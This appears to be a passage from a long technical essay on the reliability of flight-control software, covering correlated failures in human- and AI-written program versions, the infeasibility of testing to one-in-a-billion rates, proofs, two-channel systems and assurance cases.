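Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to examine simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. They counted a failure if any of a version's 241 outputs differed from a reference program's.

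The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. Given their failure rates, if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and on every one of those tests a program from the University of California also failed.

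Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers in borderline cases because of rounding error. Knight and Leveson didn't think an unclear specification caused any of the common faults they examined.

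There is a simple mathematical reason why programs can fail together even when their authors never meet. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, summarise a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The chance that two programs both fail, averaged over all inputs, is:

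> average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose one input in 100 is hard, a tenth of programmers get any given hard input wrong, and nobody gets the other inputs wrong. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 on average. Two programs fail together on one input in 10,000, because the chance of meeting a hard input is 1/100 and the chance that both programs get it wrong is 1/10 × 1/10. That is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent, in which case they would fail together on one input in a million.

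Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs can't be relied on to fail independently. As they acknowledged, this didn't mean that N-version programming is useless. They tested one small problem with mostly inexperienced programmers. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some supporters of N-version programming of making inaccurate statements about their work. Almeida and colleagues cite a later experiment by Cai and others in which better training and a stable specification greatly reduced the number of shared failures. Littlewood and Miller also used a model to show that programs from different development processes could do better than independence predicts, if the inputs that are hard for one process are easy for the other.

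An aircraft manufacturer would struggle to prove that it had achieved this. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates such software needs.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models have made it cheap to write several versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used 23 models from several companies to write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those then made no mistakes in a million tests.

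The others often failed together. At least two programs failed on each of 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages helped little. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was again about geometry. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are nearly in a line, the first circle can be much larger than the second.

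Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very poor version, which failed 10,469 times and which any two good versions would outvote. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but had almost no effect on the common one. The groups of three that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419.

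*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Taking the majority output of five programs raised the share of correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent. That was 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. The figure was 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model. Asking the models to be creative made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted value, which are often the inputs that matter most in flight.

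Both studies used older or smaller models than the best available in late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

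Studies of other tasks also suggest that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Legal questions and forecasts are very different from flight code, so these figures show only that shared errors also occur outside programming.

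### Related models as channels, authors and reviewers

Suppose three flight computers run different programs and follow the majority. Each program gives a wrong command in one flight hour out of 10,000, so p = 1/10,000. Let s be the share of each program's failures that all three have in common. The chance that the majority is wrong in a given hour is roughly:

> s × p + 3 × ((1 - s) × p)²

| Share of failures in common | Chance that the majority is wrong in one flight hour |
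|---|---|
| None | 3 in 100 million |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 20,000 |
| All | 1 in 10,000, the same as one program |

If one failure in 100 is shared, the system fails about 34 times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Nobody has measured this share for flight software written by language models. The experiments above suggest that manufacturers shouldn't assume it is close to zero, even if the models come from different companies.

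The same reasoning applies when one model writes code and another reviews it. Suppose the author misreads 10 requirements out of 1,000, and the reviewer would also misread 10. If their mistakes are independent, the reviewer has a one per cent chance of misreading each requirement the author got wrong, so on average 0.1 of the author's 10 mistakes would get past the review. If the two models share six of their ten misreadings, six mistakes get past, which is 60 times as many. Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one model to mark another's answers. The marker accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. DO-178C's rule that someone other than the author must verify critical code therefore achieves much less if a related model does the checking.

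Almeida and colleagues tried another way to get different mistakes: they paired programs generated by language models with programs that people had written before such models existed. They report that combining different kinds of program can improve reliability, though how much depends on the task and the programming language. The 777's use of control laws from the 747 is similar, since the two sets of laws come from different designs.

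Proof can catch some shared mistakes that voting misses. If people had written a contract that defined the smallest circle containing the three points, every program that calculated the wrong circle would have failed verification, however many agents had made the same mistake. But if a related model had written the contract, it might have specified the wrong circle too. Similarly, if one model writes both the learned controller's training program and the flight monitor, and in both it confuses height above sea level with height above the ground, the monitor will not intervene when the controller flies the aircraft into a hill. Engineers can reduce this risk by deriving the monitor's limits from physics, as in the 150-metre calculation, and by having a person who knows the aircraft check them.

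## How tests, proofs and operating experience combine into a case for safety

Proofs, tests, monitors and backup controllers all make a crash less likely, but the authorities also require that each catastrophic failure condition occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. How much a proof helps an aircraft meet that target depends on what else could go wrong.

### Where one in a billion comes from

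The FAA wants catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the service life of all the aircraft of one type. Rushby turns this into a number using round figures:

1. A type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million flight hours.
2. If it has ten subsystems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, there are 100 failure conditions.
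3. If each condition occurs once in a billion hours, the expected number of catastrophes in the fleet's life is 10 million × 100 / 1 billion, which is one.

If all 100 failure conditions only just met the target, the fleet would have one expected catastrophe and a 63 per cent chance of at least one, which stretches the meaning of "nobody expects one". Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a single condition at the target rate has about a 10 per cent chance of occurring among 1,000 aircraft in 30 years. In a larger fleet of 6,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day, 100 such conditions would cause an average of nearly two catastrophes a year. Airliners have far fewer catastrophes than this, so most of their failure conditions must occur far less often than the target allows.

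### Why testing can't confirm it

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a billion hours, engineers need a failure-free test so long that a worse program would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of failing. The required time t satisfies:

> e^(-t / 1 billion) = 0.05, so t is about 3 billion hours

That takes about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, or 114 years if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once.

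Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for a person with no prior opinion about a program's reliability. After the program has run for any period without a failure, that person should give it even odds of surviving another period of the same length. A billion hours without a failure would therefore justify only even odds of a second billion.

Repairing each fault as it appears improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

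If 10,000 computers each simulate flight at 100 times normal speed, they complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers then have to trust the simulation and the program that decides whether each result is correct. If that program accepts 25 degrees of elevator at every airspeed, the original limiter will pass all 3 billion hours and still break the tail at 300 knots.

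DO-178C therefore calls for good development practice instead of a measured failure rate. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described an earlier edition's approach as "some other, insufficient method of certification". Rushby asks why a few extra objectives, such as more thorough coverage tests, should reduce the chance of failure from one in 10 million to one in a billion.

### Possible perfection

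Littlewood's answer was to estimate the chance that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure however long it runs. Rushby sets out the calculation:

> chance of failure = chance that the program is imperfect × chance that an imperfect program fails

A perfect program never fails, so the chance of failure is the chance that the program is imperfect multiplied by the chance that it fails if it is imperfect. The second factor can't be more than 1, so the chance of failure is never greater than the chance of imperfection.

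A program can be assigned a probability of being imperfect, even though it either is perfect or isn't. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suggest imagining all the programs that a similar process could have produced for the same task, and asking what share of them are imperfect. With language models, engineers can produce many of these programs. When AI agents repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, 48 programs passed the acceptance tests, and 21 of them later failed at least once. Without further evidence, a program from that process has at least a 44 per cent chance of being imperfect.

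A proof mainly reduces the first factor, which is especially valuable over a long period. A program that fails once in 100,000 hours will fail about 100 times in a fleet's 10 million hours, but a program with a one per cent chance of being imperfect has at most a one per cent chance of failing, however long the fleet flies.

The first factor also matters more against an attacker, who can choose the one input that triggers a fault and so raise the second factor to 1.

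For the first factor, Rushby suggests that after a careful proof an assessor could put the chance of a dangerous error in the formal statements at about 1 in 10,000. He gives a similar figure for gaps in the analysis, and 1 in 100,000 or less for the chance that the tools accepted a false proof. These figures are judgements, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The 1 in 100,000 figure dates from 2009, when Rushby knew of no false proof that anyone had relied on in a larger project. After the Lean bugs of 2026, that figure would be hard to defend for a proof by an AI agent unless independent checkers had also accepted the proof.

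### A small doubt about the specification

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) says that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety or reliability. When there are several sources of doubt, the largest usually accounts for most of the total. The following invented figures give the chance that a limiter is imperfect for each of two reasons. The total is their sum, which slightly overstates the chance that the limiter is imperfect.

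| | People write the code and specification | AI writes the code, people write the specification | AI writes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification is dangerously wrong | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| The code breaks the specification, without a proof | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| The code breaks the specification, with a proof | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Total without a proof | 1.1% | 11% | 15% |
| Total with a proof | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

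In the first column, the proof makes coding errors 100 times less likely but reduces the total doubt by less than a tenth, because the one per cent doubt about the specification remains and is ten times as large as the doubt the proof removes. In the second column, the same proof makes the limiter about 11 times less likely to be imperfect, because the code was much less trustworthy before the proof. In the third, the proof still removes two-thirds of the doubt, but the limiter is five times as likely to be imperfect as when people write the specification.

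Even one per cent is far above the target of one in a billion. If a limiter fails once in 10 million hours, multiplying that rate by the one per cent meets the target. But engineers would need about 30 million hours without a failure to show by testing alone that the limiter fails no more often than that.

### Two channels

A second channel can supply another small factor. Littlewood and Rushby consider a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails, while channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its second is hard-wired and much simpler.

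Let pA be the chance that A fails when needed and pB the chance that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so:

> chance that the system fails ≤ pA × pB

Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs to find how often both fail, because a situation that is hard for one is often hard for the other. They can multiply program A's failure rate by pB, the probability that program B is imperfect. B is perfect or imperfect before any situation arises, so a hard situation doesn't change pB. If both figures are 1 in 10,000, the chance that the system fails on any one demand is at most 1 in 100 million.

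The result depends on several conditions. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues stress in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that B must be simple enough for perfection to be possible. The parts that connect the channels must also be simple, or engineers have to include their failures in the calculation. Littlewood and Rushby mention the Qantas A330 that pitched down in 2008. Airbus uses dissimilar programs in its flight controls, but the software meant to filter out false angle-of-attack readings had no dissimilar backup. The formula also leaves out unnecessary interventions by B. These are mostly harmless in a reactor, which shuts down, but an unnecessary pull-up can be dangerous when an aircraft is about to land.

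The hardest condition to meet concerns the assessor's own uncertainty. One mistake, such as a missed hazard, could make both channels useless. If the chance of such a mistake is C, then in the worst case:

> chance that the system fails ≤ C + pA × pB

If C is 1 in 1,000, the total is also about 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times the product of the other two figures. So a doubt that applies to both channels can cancel the benefit of having a second one, just as a doubt about the specification can cancel the benefit of a proof.

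### What tests find and what proofs find

Keles notes that a proof makes a claim about all inputs, while a failed test claims only that one bad case exists, which is easier for a person to check. Each method finds faults that the other tends to miss:

| Fault in the elevator system | Best way to find it | Why the other method may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The limiter is wrong for one command in four billion | Proof | A test would have to use that command |
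| Two events in an unusual order leave both autopilot modes on | Proof | Testers may never try that order |
| The actuator overshoots by two degrees in cold weather | Test on the aircraft | The proof assumes that the elevator moves to the commanded angle |
| The tail is weaker than the drawings suggest | Load test on a real tail | The proof takes the tail's strength as given |
| The aircraft is hard to control just before touchdown | Test flight | Nobody wrote a requirement about it |

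Littlewood and Strigini explain why tests are more informative about physical structures than about programs. Engineers can load a tail to 1.5 times the greatest expected force, and if it survives, they can reasonably expect it to survive smaller forces. Software has no equivalent test, because a limiter that gives the right answer for 7 and 8 degrees may give the wrong one for 7.3125.

Rushby therefore wants engineers to test critical software thoroughly even after proving it correct. He suggests generating tests from the formal specification and running them on the real computer, to check that the program behaves there as it does in the model. A failure at this final stage, he says, calls the whole case for the system's safety into question. The engineers would have to fix the fault and also find out which proof, assumption or tool was flawed.

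### An assurance case for a machine-written limiter

An assurance case brings this evidence together. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability has to be explicit, since no system is dependable in every respect. Suppose a language model wrote the limiter, and the engineers claim: "The limiter never allows an elevator movement that breaks the tail." They might support it like this:

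| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| A. The tail survives 1.5 times the design force | Load test on a real tail | A poor repair might weaken one aircraft's tail |
| B. The measured airspeed is never more than 10 per cent too low | Sensor tests and a comparison of three sensors | Ice might affect all three sensors |
| C. The limiter's output stays within the limit for the measured airspeed | Proof about the binary, accepted by two checkers | The checkers might share a bug |
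| D. The elevator never moves more than 5 per cent beyond the commanded angle | Tests on the ground and in flight | A worn actuator might behave differently |
| E. Gusts and other loads add no more than 15 per cent to the force | Flight measurements and weather records | A fleet may meet a worse gust |

If all five claims are true, the main claim follows by calculation. An airspeed reading 10 per cent too low raises the permitted force to (1 / 0.9)², or 1.23, times the design force. The actuator's overshoot raises this to 1.30, and the other loads raise it to 1.49, just below the 1.5 that the tail can withstand.

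The language model does not appear in any of the claims, because claim C is about this particular binary. But the engineers must show that nobody changed the binary or weakened the contract after the proof.

A limiter that always returns 0 would satisfy the main claim, so the engineers must also claim that the pilot gets the requested deflection whenever it is within the limit. A proof of the limiter's exact output for every command and airspeed supports both claims.

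### Looking for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby call their method for building such cases Assurance 2.0. They expect almost every step to work like the calculation above, where the supporting claims together guarantee the main one. A reviewer should accept a case only if nobody can think of new information that would change the decision.

People search a safety case for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt any part of it. Some defeaters, such as "the elevator overshoots by 8 per cent when the actuator is worn", contradict a claim. Others, such as "the proof was about last month's binary", only undermine the evidence for a claim. For each defeater, the engineers must refute it, change the system, or openly accept the remaining risk. They keep refuted defeaters on record so that later reviewers can see that someone has already considered the same doubt.

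Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether evidence would look the same if the claim were false. Suppose, using invented figures, there is a 10 per cent chance that the language model misread the airspeed requirement. If the code would pass the model's own tests 60 per cent of the time even after a misreading, passing them lowers the chance of a misreading only to about 6 per cent. If a person writes tests that would expose 95 per cent of misreadings, passing them lowers it to about 0.6 per cent.

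Expressing confidence in a whole case as one number is harder. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that counts how many of the known defeaters people have resolved. But resolving nine out of ten is a poor result if the remaining defeater is the possibility of ice on all three sensors. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to the claim that monitoring detects every new kind of cyber attack within a day. It notes that the method sets no threshold for sufficient confidence, so decision-makers must choose one.

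In their work on the dependability of AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby also regard random testing, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and robustness checks as very weak evidence about learned components. Hazards also depend on the application, which the developer of a general-purpose model may not know. Bloomfield and Rushby object when companies respond to risks only by adjusting the model, which they liken to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They would put a strongly assured monitor around the model. In an aircraft, the safety case for a runway camera would then depend mainly on claims about the monitor.

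Critics often say that the people who write assurance cases want the system approved, so they look for evidence that it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby share this concern and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers. Their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), recommends writing a countercase, which argues as strongly as possible that the system is unsafe.

A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review later found that its safety case had missed important dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Looking for defeaters might have helped, but a team that wants approval can fill a list with doubts it knows how to refute. The search is more convincing if someone who gains nothing from approval does it. If a language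 model does it, that model should not be related to the one that wrote the code.

### Operating experience when AI rewrites the code

Years of safe flight are strong evidence that a program is reliable, provided the program stays the same. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day accumulates about 350 million hours in 20 years. If the program never fails in that time, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 117 million hours. If AI rewrites the program every month, each version accumulates only 1.4 million hours. Even if a version never fails, engineers can then be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than once in 480,000 hours.

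Engineers can't simply add together the months that successive versions have run, because one bad change can make a reliable program arbitrarily unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini say the only apparent way to become confident in a repair is to run the new version for a long time. They add that some large systems eventually reach a stage where each repair is as likely to make the program worse as better. An older version's record may be poor evidence about a newer one, as in the A320 recall, where airlines removed the danger by going back to the previous software.

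A record of successful releases is also weak evidence about the next one. If someone starts with no opinion about the release process and sees n successes in a row, the estimated chance that the next release succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After 20 successes, the estimated chance that the next release is unsuccessful is still 1 in 22. The formula also applies only if the process stays the same, so it does not hold if the company has replaced its language model.

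When new software replaces old, a proof can preserve some of the value of experience with the old version. If the contract specifies the limiter's output for every command and airspeed, and both versions meet it, then they always give the same output, so years of flying with the old version still support the contract and the assumptions about sensors and loads. But if the contract requires only that the output stay within the limit, the new version may behave differently in flight, and the old version's record provides much less evidence about it.

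A new version of the software may be less safe than the old one even if their outputs are identical. It may take longer to run or have less protection against corrupted data, so engineers have to prove or test those properties again at each release.

They can also leave the monitor unchanged while AI rewrites the software it watches, so that the monitor's record keeps growing. But that record grows slowly, because the monitor's most important function is tested only when it has to act. If it acts once in 100,000 flight hours, it will act about 175 times a year across the fleet of 6,000 aircraft. A year without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the monitor fails less than once in 58 activations.
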